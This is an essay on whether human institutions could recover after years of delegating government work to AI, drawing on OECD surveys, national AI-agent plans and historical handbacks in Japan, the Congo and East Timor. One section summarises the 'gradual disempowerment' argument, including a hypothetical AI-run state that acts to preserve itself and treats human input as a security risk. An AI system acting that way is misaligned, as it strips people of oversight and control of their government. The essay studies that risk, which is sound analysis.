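# Can Human Institutions Recover After Long Periods of Delegating Governance to AI?

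## What it would mean to take government back from AI

Taking government back from AI would mean returning public work to people after AI systems had done it for a long time. Governments have begun to delegate such work. Delegation here means giving a task or decision to another party to carry out, whether or not formal authority moves too. A handback is the return of delegated tasks and decisions to the institution that gave them up, or to its successor. No country has attempted a handback from AI at scale, because AI has not yet run much of any government for long. Whether one could succeed after years or decades matters now, because if handbacks are hard, governments can't delegate freely and count on fixing their mistakes later, and some choices that look like routine software purchases are close to permanent.

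Suppose an agency that decides disability benefit claims once employed 2,000 caseworkers, who each decided 200 claims a year, or 400,000 in total. Then an AI system took over the decisions. Twenty years later, a new government passes a law requiring humans to decide every claim from the first of next month. These figures are invented, but a real agency would face similar arithmetic.

Suppose caseworkers serve from age 25 to 65 and their ages were evenly spread when the system arrived. Half of them have now reached retirement age, even if nobody quit early. The youngest of the rest is 45 and last decided a claim at 25, under rules that parliament has since amended many times. If the agency can find 500 people able to work at half the old pace, they will decide about 960 claims a week while 7,700 arrive, so the backlog will grow by more than 6,700 a week. The obvious remedy is to switch the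 system back on. That would be re-delegation, which means handing tasks over again soon after taking them back because the outside party still does them better or more cheaply.

The new law did everything a law can do.

### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

The government in this example wanted the agency's work back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that such a government would arise. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. The paper's argument about states starts from the question of why governments look after their citizens at all.

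Elections are part of the answer, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible part, the state's need for people, may matter more. States need workers to tax, soldiers and police to keep order, and officials to run the offices. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed states toward more inclusive institutions over time, because states had to run schools to get a skilled workforce and offer soldiers something to get a motivated army. Dictatorships are also under this pressure, since they need people to staff the secret police.

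AI could weaken the need at each of these points. If AI systems produce much of the economy's output, tax revenue would come from their profits, and the government would lose a reason to care whether citizens are educated and productive. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others bring a government down. Automated forces would remove that check, and automated surveillance might let a government stop protests before they form. AI that drafts and interprets legislation could also make the law so intricate that people would need more AI to navigate it.

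Governments would adopt AI without anyone plotting it, because rival states do and because it costs less than officials and applies rules more consistently. They would also like the control it gives them, since software that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

The nearest thing to observed evidence for this part of the argument is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and they can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison supports the tax step fairly well. It supports the other steps less, because an oil monarchy still needs human clerks and police. If AI supplied both the money and the staff, the effect could be stronger than anything recorded in oil states, but that is an extrapolation.

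Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, life under the AI-run state may be good. Crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve. People still vote and politicians still sign the laws, but the politicians ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet, but their reviews depend on more AI. In absolute disempowerment, the state no longer serves human interests. It acts to preserve itself, its rules are incomprehensible to the people under them, and it treats human input as a source of error or a security risk. People might struggle to keep basic freedoms.

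Kulveit and colleagues write that the process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, for reasons that reinforce one another. People usually correct a government by voting, striking, withholding taxes, disobeying orders or, as a last resort, revolting. Most of these methods work because the state needs the people who use them, so replacing those people with AI also removes their means of correcting the government. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income, it eases their economic loss but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. A country that reverses course alone risks falling behind those that don't. People may also have trouble recognising the harm, since things may be going well by ordinary measures.

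Each link in this chain of incentives is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong any link is or how fast it would act. They list indicators that could be tracked but report no measurements of them. They also think intervention is possible today, so their claim of irreversibility concerns a late stage of the process. The objections to that claim are easier to weigh after looking at the historical cases.

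Nobody could order a handback under absolute disempowerment, but under relative disempowerment a parliament still sits and can still pass a law like the one the benefits agency received. The question of recovery therefore arises only in the second case. The argument explains why a state might never want its work back, and why citizens might be unable to change that. It offers much less on whether people could do the work if everyone agreed that they should. The closest it comes is a remark that, in the economy, firms and individuals stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over the tasks. Civil services could easily do the same.

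### Formal authority and the ability to use it

Formal authority is the legal right to decide. A legislature can return it to human institutions in a day, and in many delegations they never give it up. The benefits agency may have been the legal decision-maker for all twenty years, with a director's name at the foot of every letter. But on the first of the month it lacked the ability to use its authority. That ability has at least three components: state capacity, expertise and legitimacy. They fail in different ways and must be measured differently.

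State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes, keeping order and paying benefits. For a whole country, economists often look at tax revenue as a share of national income, reasoning that a state that can tax can probably do other difficult things. For a single agency, the natural measures are the share of cases it decides within the legal deadline and the share of its decisions that are upheld on appeal.

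While AI does the work, these measures will look excellent but won't show what people could do alone. The relevant quantity is fallback capacity, the share of a delegated job that people could do at once if the delegate stopped. At the imaginary agency, it is 50,000 claims out of 400,000, or 12.5 percent. An agency could measure its own fallback capacity before a crisis by giving officials a random sample of live cases to handle without access to the AI system, then comparing their speed and error rate with the old standard.

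Expertise is the trained people, working knowledge and records that an institution needs to do its job. The number of staff who have decided cases unaided in the past few years, and the time it takes to train a newcomer to an agreed standard, would be better measures of it than headcount. An agency might keep all 2,000 posts but fill them with people who watch a dashboard instead of deciding cases. Records need a separate test, which is whether an outsider can work out from the file why a claim failed.

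Expertise disappears in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had because a tool or another party now does the work. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire the skill because the work that taught it has gone. Over twenty years, never-skilling probably does more damage, because the people who once had the skill have retired. It's also harder to undo, because people who never learned the skill need full training rather than a refresher course.

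Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that an institution has the right to decide, which makes them comply without force. Surveys of trust are the usual measure, but a better one is arguably behaviour, such as how many people pay their taxes without a threat and how many accept a ruling that goes against them. Citing the political scientist Margaret Levi, Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic functions such as tax collection depend on widespread voluntary compliance.

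After twenty years of government by AI, people might not automatically regard human officials as legitimate. Claimants who have always had an answer in an afternoon could see a caseworker who takes five months, and whose mood may affect the decision, as less fair than the AI system. But anger at the AI system's decisions could also prompt the return to human government, in which case the officials would start with goodwill that they could later lose.

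The components also affect each other. A backlog is a failure of capacity that usually begins as a shortage of expertise, and if it lasts it reduces legitimacy. Fewer people then comply voluntarily, and enforcing the rules on the rest takes staff that the agency doesn't have. A government with money can fix some of this quickly by paying for offices, computers and even foreign advisers, but it can't hire an official with fifteen years' experience of the country's own benefit law if no such person exists.

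Kulveit and colleagues suggest political indicators that include the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces. These would measure how far delegation has gone, but not how well a government could recover from it. Two governments could have identical readings and very different prospects of recovery if only one had kept its people in practice at governing.

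### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

The broadest count comes from the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey chapter from the organisation of mostly rich democracies. In 35 of 36 member countries, the government uses AI somewhere. Between the 2023 and 2025 rounds of the survey, the share using it in internal processes rose from 70 to 86 percent, and the share using it in public services rose from 67 to 75 percent. Only 36 percent use it in policymaking. A country is counted even if just one ministry uses a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work has moved to AI. The latest round covers 2023 and 2024, before the current push toward agents, and the United States and Germany did not take part.

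In most of the cases the OECD found, AI assists officials. The most common use of generative AI is to help them draft, search and summarise. A few systems already in use go further in narrow jobs. Iceland's chatbot Askur handles 90 percent of the correspondence that citizens send through the central government portal. In Brazil, a system named Alice screens public purchasing for signs of fraud. In 2023 it checked nearly 191,000 purchases and prompted 203 audits, and with its help the time to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8. Even at this early stage, giving that job back to people could add more than a year to an audit if processing times returned to 400 days.

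In the same survey, only 6 of the 36 countries keep an open register of the algorithms they use, and 11 audit AI systems after putting them into service. A government will have trouble taking tasks back from AI if it doesn't know which ones it has delegated.

AI agents change what officials would have to take back. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems that plan and carry out the steps towards a goal, within boundaries, after a person has set both. The officials in the group, writing in their own name, think capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Officials may gradually stop knowing what a good decision looks like if an agent handles cases from start to finish, whereas they still need that knowledge when they use a drafting tool.

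The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers and directors general on how fast they adopt the agents. In May, the same office announced, the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. By June, Virgin Radio Dubai reported, more than 300 officials and specialists from 50 federal bodies had met for the workshop that opened the implementation phase, where teams were still identifying which services to put first.

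The 50 percent figure is a target, and that delegation has not yet happened. But the incentives are already in place. A minister assessed on speed of adoption has little reason to keep a manual process running alongside the new one. The April announcement describes training in AI tools, which is a different skill from deciding a case without them.

On 20 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁) began giving ministries an agent tool on Gennai, the government's own AI platform, which serves about 180,000 officials. The agency published a standard with rules for its use the same day, and the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes both in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*. This first tool carries out several tasks from one instruction and returns finished files. A more powerful tool that can chain together hundreds of steps is due around December, and only staff who pass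 a literacy check will get it.

Under the standard, officials must understand the content, basis and limits of what the AI produces. They make the final decision and are responsible for the result, and they may not paste unchecked output into official documents. According to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*, on 30 October the Digital Agency began testing a tool that drafts answers to parliamentary questions, and the agency likewise said that judgement stays with officials, who finalise the answers.

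On paper, then, Japan has delegated tasks and kept the decisions. The standard even includes a duty to maintain expertise and judgement while using AI, which is unusual and directly addresses the problem of the imaginary agency. But this is one of eleven basic principles for users, and the first is that officials should use AI actively. We would need evidence, beyond the rule itself, to know whether a busy official approving the fortieth draft of the day is still exercising judgement. The standard also calls for AI that Japan can replace and that a foreign supplier cannot cut off. That protects the government against losing a vendor, but AI would still be doing the work after a switch to another model.

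Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁) wants officials to write down the know-how they have built up over long careers as "skills" that AI agents can run and ministries can share (*ガバメントAI源内の展開状況*, 2026). This could make it much easier to hand the work back to people later, because it would preserve tacit knowledge in writing. But it could also remove the next generation's reason to learn the work, and instructions written for an agent may not teach a person much.

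The other project concerns local government. *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the internal affairs ministry has set up a study group on AI agents for municipalities that cannot find enough staff, with a final report due around summer 2027. In those towns AI would fill posts that are already empty, so there might be no staff to take the work back later.

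Estonia is often listed with these two countries, but it belongs there only in part. In June its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for digital identities for AI agents, which would let them act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others can verify (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). An owner might allow an agent only to view data, to prepare a payment, or to spend up to a fixed sum (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). In *Built for Delegation*, a personal essay on the plan, Ilves (2026) explains that it extends the country's existing system of delegated authority and gives agents no legal personhood, although some headlines said Estonia was granting rights to bots.

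The plan has since shrunk. By October the draft covered only individuals, with one agent each, and experts were warning of security risks (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). The agents would deal with the state on citizens' behalf, so the bill delegates no government work. Its register of who authorised which agent is relevant to a handback because most OECD governments lack a comparable record for their own systems.

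### Why the nearest evidence comes from outside administrations

None of these governments has an agency that AI agents have run for even two years, let alone twenty. The best historical evidence about recovery therefore comes from government by external administrators, meaning foreign states, international bodies or contractors that run government functions for a population they do not answer to.

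Rule by outsiders resembles AI delegation more closely than it may look. Outsiders have run courts, police forces, treasuries and customs services for years, sometimes generations, while local people held junior posts or none, which is never-skilling on a national scale. The outsiders often brought their own soldiers and sometimes their own money, so they needed the population's cooperation less, which is the condition that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Most usefully, many of these administrations formally handed over authority on a known date, so historians can follow what happened to tax collection, public order and trust in the months and years afterwards.

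Failed automation projects use technology closer to AI, and a few agencies have taken decisions back from them. But those projects usually covered one programme for a few years, and people who remembered the old way of working were still around. Studies of how pilots or doctors perform after losing an automated aid measure individuals, and an institution can fail even when its members are competent. Only the outside administrations ran a whole government for a long time. They differ from AI in important ways, most obviously in that the outsiders were people, who could train successors and eventually wanted to go home.

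These cases are informative because they differ in how much of the work of government local people were doing before outside rule ended. Japanese ministries had kept operating throughout the Allied occupation, which ended in 1952, whereas Belgians had held nearly all the senior posts in the Congo when Belgium left in 1960.

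## Japan in 1952 and the Congo in 1960: handbacks with and without trained officials

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, bombing had left nearly 9 million people homeless and the national food distribution system had collapsed. But the cabinet, parliament and ministries were intact and ready to cooperate, according to *America's Role in Nation-Building*, a history from the research organisation RAND. The United States, which led the Allied occupation, had very few people who knew both Japanese and the technical side of government, and it wanted to save troops. So on the eve of the occupation it decided to rule through the existing ministries, whereas in Germany the Allies set up their own military governments.

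### How the occupation gave its orders

General Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), a name also used for his headquarters. The headquarters had nine sections that roughly matched the Japanese cabinet. The sections wrote directives that set out tasks in broad terms. Until the end of 1947, they usually sent these through a liaison office staffed by Japan's Foreign Ministry. Japanese officials worked out the details and parliament debated them. SCAP staff checked the proposals and could step in if they disliked the result. In the prefectures, small American teams watched how governors and mayors carried out the orders and reported back.

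SCAP supervised the reform of Japan, a country of more than 70 million people, with a small staff. It employed 1,550 officers and civilians in April 1946 and about 3,500 at its peak in 1948. Only about a quarter of the peak staff, fewer than 900 people, administered the reform programme.

Japanese ministries did most of the work. The army and navy ministries, under new names, disbanded their own forces, and Japanese officials disposed of the weapons. Between October 1945 and December 1946, more than 5.1 million soldiers, officials and settlers came home from overseas. The Japanese government organised and paid for the operation, while the US Navy supervised it and the US military lent about half of the ships.

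SCAP, the Allied occupation authority, could overrule Japanese officials on anything. When it disliked the government's proposals for a new constitution, its own staff wrote one in two weeks, and the cabinet eventually accepted it. But from mid-1947 MacArthur encouraged the ministries to resume their normal powers over domestic affairs, apart from the economy. Much of the handback therefore happened almost five years before the occupation formally ended in 1952.

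The Americans took formal authority in Japan but left the work to the officials who already did it. The imaginary benefits agency did the opposite, keeping its authority but giving up the work. Because Japan's officials had not lost their skills, there is a limit to what we can learn from Japan about recovery.

### Whom the purge removed

The occupation could still have emptied the ministries by dismissing their staff. In January 1946 SCAP issued the first of a series of orders barring from public life people who had promoted militarism. SCAP judged people by the posts they had held during the war, whatever they had done in them. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allied Occupation of Japan, 1945-52* points out that a mayor or school principal who had left his post in 1944 would have escaped the ban.

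The purge eventually removed about 210,000 people, including some 167,000 military officers and 34,892 politicians. Only 1,809 were bureaucrats, less than 1 percent, probably in part because bureaucrats were carrying out the purge. They also gained from the vacancies it created. TIME's *Japan* (1946) reported that when five ministers on the Allied blacklist resigned, the prime minister replaced them with veteran conservatives and bureaucrats.

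Keeping the officials had political drawbacks. SCAP purged Ichiro Hatoyama, a party leader, on the day he was recommended as the next prime minister, and Shigeru Yoshida took his place. *Occupation Authorities, the Hatoyama Purge* describes a long period of rule by Yoshida's bureaucratic school of politicians as an unintended effect of that decision. Hans Baerwald, who wrote a history of the purge, saw drawbacks as well as benefits in relying on the ministries, according to The Washington Note's *Hans Baerwald and the Purge of Japanese Leaders*. Officials who had served the wartime state helped decide how far the reforms went. An institution that depends on its existing experts to survive a transition will struggle to hold them to account.

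### Japan after April 1952

Japan regained its sovereignty in April 1952, and the same ministries carried on. *America's Role in Nation-Building* reports that the bureaucracy came out of the occupation stronger than ever, the only group in the political elite whose power had grown through both the war and the occupation. A later RAND volume, *The UN's Role in Nation-Building*, rates the occupation "very successful" because Japan was an economically stable democracy within a decade. That rating applies to the country as a whole and is little evidence of how any one ministry performed in 1953, but it would be hard to reconcile with a serious administrative failure after the Americans left.

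Problems are most likely to show in policing, because the occupation dismantled the existing police system. SCAP dissolved the police branch that had enforced limits on speech and thought, and split the national police into local forces. In 1947 it abolished the Home Ministry, which had directed them. The Japanese government objected that it had no other stabilising force. The reform worked in many ways, but it left Japan without a domestic force that could deal with large-scale unrest until 1950. That year the Americans, short of troops because of the Korean War, asked Japan to create a National Police Reserve of up to 75,000 men. The Japanese government recentralised the police at the end of the occupation.

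So even a state with many trained officials had a gap of about three years in the function that outsiders had dismantled. Japan never fully resumed its own external defence. Under a security treaty that continued after the occupation, the United States kept its bases and agreed to protect Japan.

### What Belgium left in the Congo

Belgium took over the Congo from its king, Leopold II, in 1908. Its policy was that Africans should not hold posts until they were qualified, and it brought in officials from Belgium to do the work. Rietkerk, in *In Pursuit of Development*, a history of UN aid that draws heavily on UN records, notes that at independence in 1960 there were no Congolese doctors, judges, army officers, engineers, secondary school teachers or top administrators.

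According to Global Black History, a popular history website, three Congolese held posts in the top three grades of the civil service in 1959, and Belgians held the other 4,872. The exact numbers may be unreliable given the source, but the proportion is consistent with Rietkerk's account.

Writers more often cite the number of university graduates, which was sixteen. *Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later* makes a fair objection to this figure. The Catholic Church did promote Congolese, and by 1960 about 3,000 had attended seminaries, where the training was rigorous and included Latin and Greek. More than 500 were priests. The country therefore had many more educated people than the sixteen graduates. But it lacked people who had run a customs service or drawn up a budget, which seminaries didn't teach, so the count of senior posts is a better guide to the problem than the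 number of degrees.

In the Congo, never-skilling was a matter of policy. Many children went to primary school, but few went further. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, ranks the Congo sixth in Africa for primary enrolment in 1960 and twelfth for secondary, and concludes that colonial policy aimed more at social order than at training an elite. Lovanium University opened in 1954 and had 485 students by 1959, so more graduates were coming. But Thomas Kanza, one of the first graduates and later the country's representative at the UN, recalled that in the late 1950s the Belgians still expected to supervise the Congo for at least another ten years.

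They had about five months. At talks in Brussels in January and February 1960, Belgian and Congolese leaders agreed on independence for 30 June.

### From the mutiny to the empty offices

The plan for the Congo was a gradual handback, with Belgian officials training their successors. According to a booklet from Belgium's AfricaMuseum, Belgium went into the Brussels talks wanting to keep control of finance, defence and foreign affairs, and the Congolese delegates proposed instead that Belgian officials stay on as advisers and technicians. The provisional constitution implied that each new minister would have a Belgian adviser.

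The army was to change even less. Its soldiers were Congolese, but all its officers were Belgian. Before independence, Patrice Lumumba, the future first prime minister, asked whether those officers would transfer to a Congolese army. The Belgian minister, De Schrijver, answered that after 30 June the force would remain as it was, according to *Les soldats de Bula Matari* (2022).

The plan lasted less than a week. Shortly after independence, the Belgian commander wrote "before independence = after independence" on a blackboard. Rietkerk treats news of this as the trigger for the mutiny that began on 4 July. RAND puts more weight on the soldiers' low pay and their belief that the new politicians were enriching themselves. Attacks on Belgian civilians began on 5 July, and Europeans started to flee on 7 July. On 9 July Belgium ordered in thousands of troops without the Congolese government's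 consent. Two days later the mining province of Katanga declared independence, taking 60 percent of the country's tax revenue with it.

The historian Catherine Hoskyns, whom Rietkerk cites, estimated that 5,589 of the 8,235 Belgian civil servants in the Congo left in July and another 1,129 in August, a total of 82 percent in two months. The Finance Ministry had employed 150 Belgians at independence, and all of them had left by the end of August.

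Lower-level clerks filled some of the vacant posts, and others stayed empty. The courts, customs, post, telecommunications and airport control towers lost the people who ran them. At Matadi, the main seaport, the staff fled, the port closed and the shipping channel silted up, which cut off imported food. Tax revenue from the provinces stopped, and by late July the government was at risk of missing its August payroll.

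Congolese ministers had full legal authority throughout. Joseph Lutula, the agriculture minister, told the head of the UN's civilian operation that he did not want to sign any paper that UN staff hadn't approved. "Frankly I feel incompetent and insecure," he said.

### How the United Nations filled the posts

The government asked for UN military help on 12 July, and the first troops arrived three days later. A civilian operation began alongside them under Sture Linner, a Swede with experience in mining and relief work. On 11 August, the UN agreed to provide ordinary advisers and, for the first time, experts with much heavier administrative responsibilities. The most senior of them formed a Consultative Group, which people called the shadow cabinet, with a specialist for each main field of government.

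Some of this worked quickly. Medical teams from eighteen countries were in the field by the end of August. Victor Umbricht, a Swiss banker, and Robert West, an American economist who was already doing research in the Congo, helped set up a council to control the currency until the country had a central bank. West himself judged that by the end of 1960 the UN had halted the economic decline and put emergency arrangements in place to prevent a collapse. A $5 million American grant, sent through the UN, also helped by paying teachers and other public employees that autumn.

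But the UN had far too few civilian staff in the Congo. In mid-September it had 144, about one for every 47 Belgian officials who had left, and at the end of 1961 it had 426. The posting was dangerous and turnover was high.

The experts also had trouble with legitimacy. Linner knew that the Congolese might see the UN as the heir of Belgian rule, and he wanted Africans in sensitive jobs. Robert Gardiner, a Ghanaian economist, led the work on the civil service. But UN staff had to act on their own when a ministry had nobody in charge, and Congolese politicians across the spectrum accused the UN of planning to make the country a trust territory. By early 1961, hostile groups were attacking and arresting the UN's civilian staff. Relations improved only after Gardiner and two other African officials toured the rival capitals that spring and agreed that the Congo would choose its own technical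 personnel.

In September 1960 the Congo's army chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, removed the politicians from power and installed a government made up mostly of Lovanium students. They were bright, but most had never administered anything, so they turned to their Belgian professors for advice. By January 1961, according to an American intelligence estimate, 3,000 Belgians had returned and more than 2,000 were working for the government in the capital, Léopoldville (now Kinshasa). A UN report that November found that Belgian advisers greatly outnumbered UN staff in most ministries and still had the decisive voice in policy. The report attributed this partly to the Belgians' unmatched experience of the country.

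The Congo began re-delegating governance to Belgians within about six months of independence, even though the UN objected and many Congolese had good reason to distrust Belgium. Some ministers thought Belgian help was less intrusive than the UN's.

### Training replacements

The UN began training Congolese staff almost at once. In November 1960, according to UN records, 178 officials from 16 departments started an accelerated course for senior civil servants. RAND gives a figure of 300 for what seems to be the same course. A new National School of Law and Administration trained judges and legal advisers from February 1961. By the end of 1962, 9,464 Congolese had attended UN courses and 332 had studied abroad with UN support.

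These totals record attendance, and a person who has taken a short course may still be unable to run a department. The services' recovery is more informative, and its speed varied widely from one service to another.

| Service | Emergency cover | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Foreign teams in place by the end of August 1960 | First group of 61 retrained Congolese doctors due in 1963, and 51 more in 1964 |
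| Secondary schools | Agreement in October 1960 to recruit 500 teachers, after the school year should have started | Enrolment almost three times the pre-independence level by 1963 |
| Central finances | Emergency controls by the end of 1960 | Government unable to meet its budget obligations during the Katangan secession, which ended in January 1963 |
| Senior administration | UN advisers from August 1960 | Belgian advisers still dominant in November 1961 |
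| Army | UN troops from 15 July 1960 | Still undisciplined and preying on civilians when the UN force left in June 1964 |

A service could resume long before Congolese people were able to run it. Patients had foreign doctors within weeks, but the first Congolese doctors took three years to qualify. They could qualify that quickly only because they had already worked as medical assistants in the colonial health service. The assistants had kept clinics going with Catholic nuns after the Belgian doctors fled, and the UN helped send them to France and Switzerland to complete a medical degree. The senior civil service had no comparable group, because the Belgians had not let Congolese officials do a similar share of the work.

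Secondary schools expanded fastest, with help from more than 550 teachers recruited by the UN, so this was more a recovery of the service than a handback. Primary schools had a problem that training more teachers could not have fixed. Over 1962 and 1963, more than 20,000 primary teachers went unpaid because provincial authorities diverted their wages.

The army hardly recovered. The UN never managed to disarm or retrain it, partly because Mobutu and President Joseph Kasavubu saw an intact army as protection against a UN takeover. After the secession ended, the United States and the Soviet Union offered training, but the UN secretary-general turned them down to stay neutral. Mobutu, whose support came from rank-and-file soldiers, also resisted reform.

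The UN's civilian programme in the Congo was still growing when its troops went home. UN Peacekeeping puts the peak at about 2,000 experts in 1963 and 1964. Better funding and safer conditions explain part of that growth, so it doesn't prove the ministries were getting weaker. But four years after independence, the Congolese government was using more UN experts than it had during the emergency, and technical assistance continued after the operation formally closed.

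RAND adds that UN advisers had strengthened the central bureaucracy, which seems to have made it easier for Mobutu to concentrate power when he seized the state for good in 1965. The state had regained some capacity but not its legitimacy. Hoskyns, quoted in *Stabilization Operations and Nation-Building* (2005), judged that Western support could keep Mobutu's alliance in power but could not make its rule effective or acceptable to most people.

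### Whether retained staff explain the difference

Japan kept its officials and did well, while the Congo had none of its own and did badly. The two countries differed in too many other ways for this pair of cases to establish that having officials caused the difference in outcomes.

Japan's ministries came from a state that had governed itself for generations. The vast majority of Japanese still supported the emperor, and he told them to accept the surrender, so the occupation faced no revolt. Colonial powers had drawn the Congo's borders around hundreds of ethnic groups, and its first national political party was founded in 1958.

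The outside powers also had different interests in the two countries. By 1947 the United States was coming to see Japan as a future ally against communism, and a competent Japanese government suited it. Belgium had huge investments to protect in the Congo, most of all in Katanga, where its soldiers and officers helped the secession survive. The Soviet Union and the United States backed rival Congolese politicians. In January 1961 Lumumba was murdered in Katanga, with Katangan troops and Belgian officers directly involved. By then four governments claimed to rule all or part of the country.

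The two countries' finances differed just as sharply. MacArthur obtained $250 million for food, fertiliser, fuel and medicine for Japan in the 1946–47 budget, and the figure reached $497 million two years later. The first two UN grants to the Congolese government came to $15 million, though for a much smaller population. The Congo had also lost an estimated $200 million to capital flight in 1959 alone, before it lost Katanga's taxes. RAND thinks these finances would have challenged even experienced Belgian officials.

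Comparing Katanga with the rest of the Congo removes some of these differences. Katanga had the same colonial history and the same lack of trained Congolese, but its leader, Moise Tshombe, kept his Belgian administrators until 1963. According to RAND, he maintained security and administrative efficiency. This is decent evidence that experienced staff mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because Katanga also had the mines, the revenue and a better-disciplined force under Belgian officers.

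An agricultural research institute that served both the Congo and neighbouring Ruanda-Urundi, which Belgium still governed, offers a smaller comparison. Nasr (1960), in *Second periodic report on the general situation in Ruanda-Urundi*, a confidential memo to the UN secretary-general, reported that the Congo branch had virtually dissolved after nearly all its Belgian staff left. The Ruanda-Urundi branch suffered no serious disruption. It had received almost full autonomy before 30 June, so it did not depend on the Congo branch. Ruanda-Urundi had also avoided a mutiny, and the authorities there had disarmed their Congolese soldiers as a precaution.

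Belgians kept the administration running in both Katanga and Ruanda-Urundi. Ruanda-Urundi had only four Africans above the most junior grade that Nasr lists. Both places show that a government works better when experienced people stay in their jobs, but neither had handed its administration over to local people. Katanga had postponed that handover, and the presence of the Belgian officials it depended on made Tshombe look like a puppet to his opponents.

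The mutiny also complicates the comparison. The soldiers rebelled against an army in which no Congolese could be an officer, so excluding Congolese from senior posts helped to cause the crisis that drove the Belgians out. It also ensured that nobody was ready to replace them. Some of the disorder that looks like a rival explanation for the Congo's collapse was therefore partly a result of the same policy.

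Staff retention probably accounts for much of the difference in the first months, when Japanese ministries carried out complicated orders and Congolese ministries could not pay their employees without outside help. It accounts for less of what followed. With a few thousand experienced Congolese officials, the country could have kept its customs posts and control towers open in July 1960, and it would have had less need to invite the Belgians back. Those officials would still have faced a secession backed from abroad and an army that nobody controlled.

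## East Timor: a government built by outsiders and handed over in 2002

East Timor, now called Timor-Leste, is a better test than the Congo of whether outsiders can train their own replacements when they set out to do so. The UN governed the territory of about 740,000 people itself and had nearly 31 months to prepare local people to take over, whereas it arrived in the Congo after the government had collapsed.

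On 30 August 1999, after four centuries of Portuguese rule and 24 years of Indonesian rule, 78.5 percent of East Timor's voters chose independence. Indonesian troops and local militias responded by killing about 1,500 people, burning towns and driving hundreds of thousands from their homes. An Australian-led force restored order. On 25 October the Security Council created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET). Its head, the Brazilian diplomat Sergio Vieira de Mello, held all legislative and executive power and controlled the courts. He called the job "benevolent despotism", according to *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (Lemay-Hebert, 2011).

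### Who was left to do the work

Under Indonesian rule, few Timorese were trained for senior or middle management, and those who worked in the courts were mostly clerks. After the Indonesians left, the territory had no judges and only about 70 people with even basic legal training, according to *International Support to Peace-Building Efforts in East Timor* (Hasegawa, 2004). Hasegawa was deputy head of the UN mission that followed UNTAET when he wrote it.

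Estimates of how many officials fled seem to conflict. Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Transitional Authority*, part of a University of Notre Dame database, reports that most qualified people fled. The World Bank estimated in 1999 that only 20 to 25 percent of civil servants had left. Both could be right if mainly senior officials left, which would have left the territory with many of its teachers and clerks but hardly anyone who had run a department.

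UNTAET filled the gap with foreigners and at first kept most of them in the capital, Dili. In January 2000 it had 174 professional staff there and 17 across the 13 districts. A year later, 1,148 UN staff and volunteers worked in the part of the mission that was meant to become the government. On 31 March 2002, seven weeks before independence, UN Peacekeeping counted 737 international and 1,745 local civilian staff in UNTAET, as well as 1,288 foreign police officers.

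Local staff outnumbered foreigners by more than two to one, but this ratio is a poor measure of how many Timorese were learning to govern. UN missions hire many of their local staff as interpreters, drivers, guards and clerks. People in these jobs don't learn to draw up a national budget, and the jobs end when the mission leaves.

The future government had its own payroll of 10,554 posts. UNTAET filled the junior posts first, hiring more than 7,000 Timorese by the end of 2000 and 9,633 by the end of 2001. Foreigners kept the senior posts longest, so Timorese had the least time to learn the most difficult work. By July 2001 Timorese officials headed all 13 districts and 20 central offices, but the United Nations (2001) expected most civil servants to have held their posts for only 6 to 12 months at independence.

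### From a consultative council to independence

UNTAET shared power in stages. In December 1999 it set up a National Consultative Council of 11 Timorese and 4 UN members. The council discussed draft regulations, but only Vieira de Mello could make law. Xanana Gusmão, who had led the guerrilla resistance to Indonesia, recalled that the members were there "to put our rubber stamp on Sergio's regulations". José Ramos-Horta, the resistance's best-known diplomat, refused to join.

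Some UN officials were unhappy too. Jarat Chopra, who ran UNTAET's district administration, resigned in March 2000 because he thought the UN had no meaningful timetable for transferring power. Thirteen UN district administrators then signed a protest against autocratic decisions in Dili. By April, six months into the mission, some Timorese leaders wanted the UN to leave promptly.

That summer, Vieira de Mello replaced the council with an all-Timorese National Council, which eventually had 36 members and could propose and amend regulations. He also formed a cabinet in which Timorese took charge of internal administration, infrastructure, economic affairs and social affairs, while UN officials kept finance, justice, political affairs, and police and emergency services. For the first time in UN history, international staff worked under local ministers.

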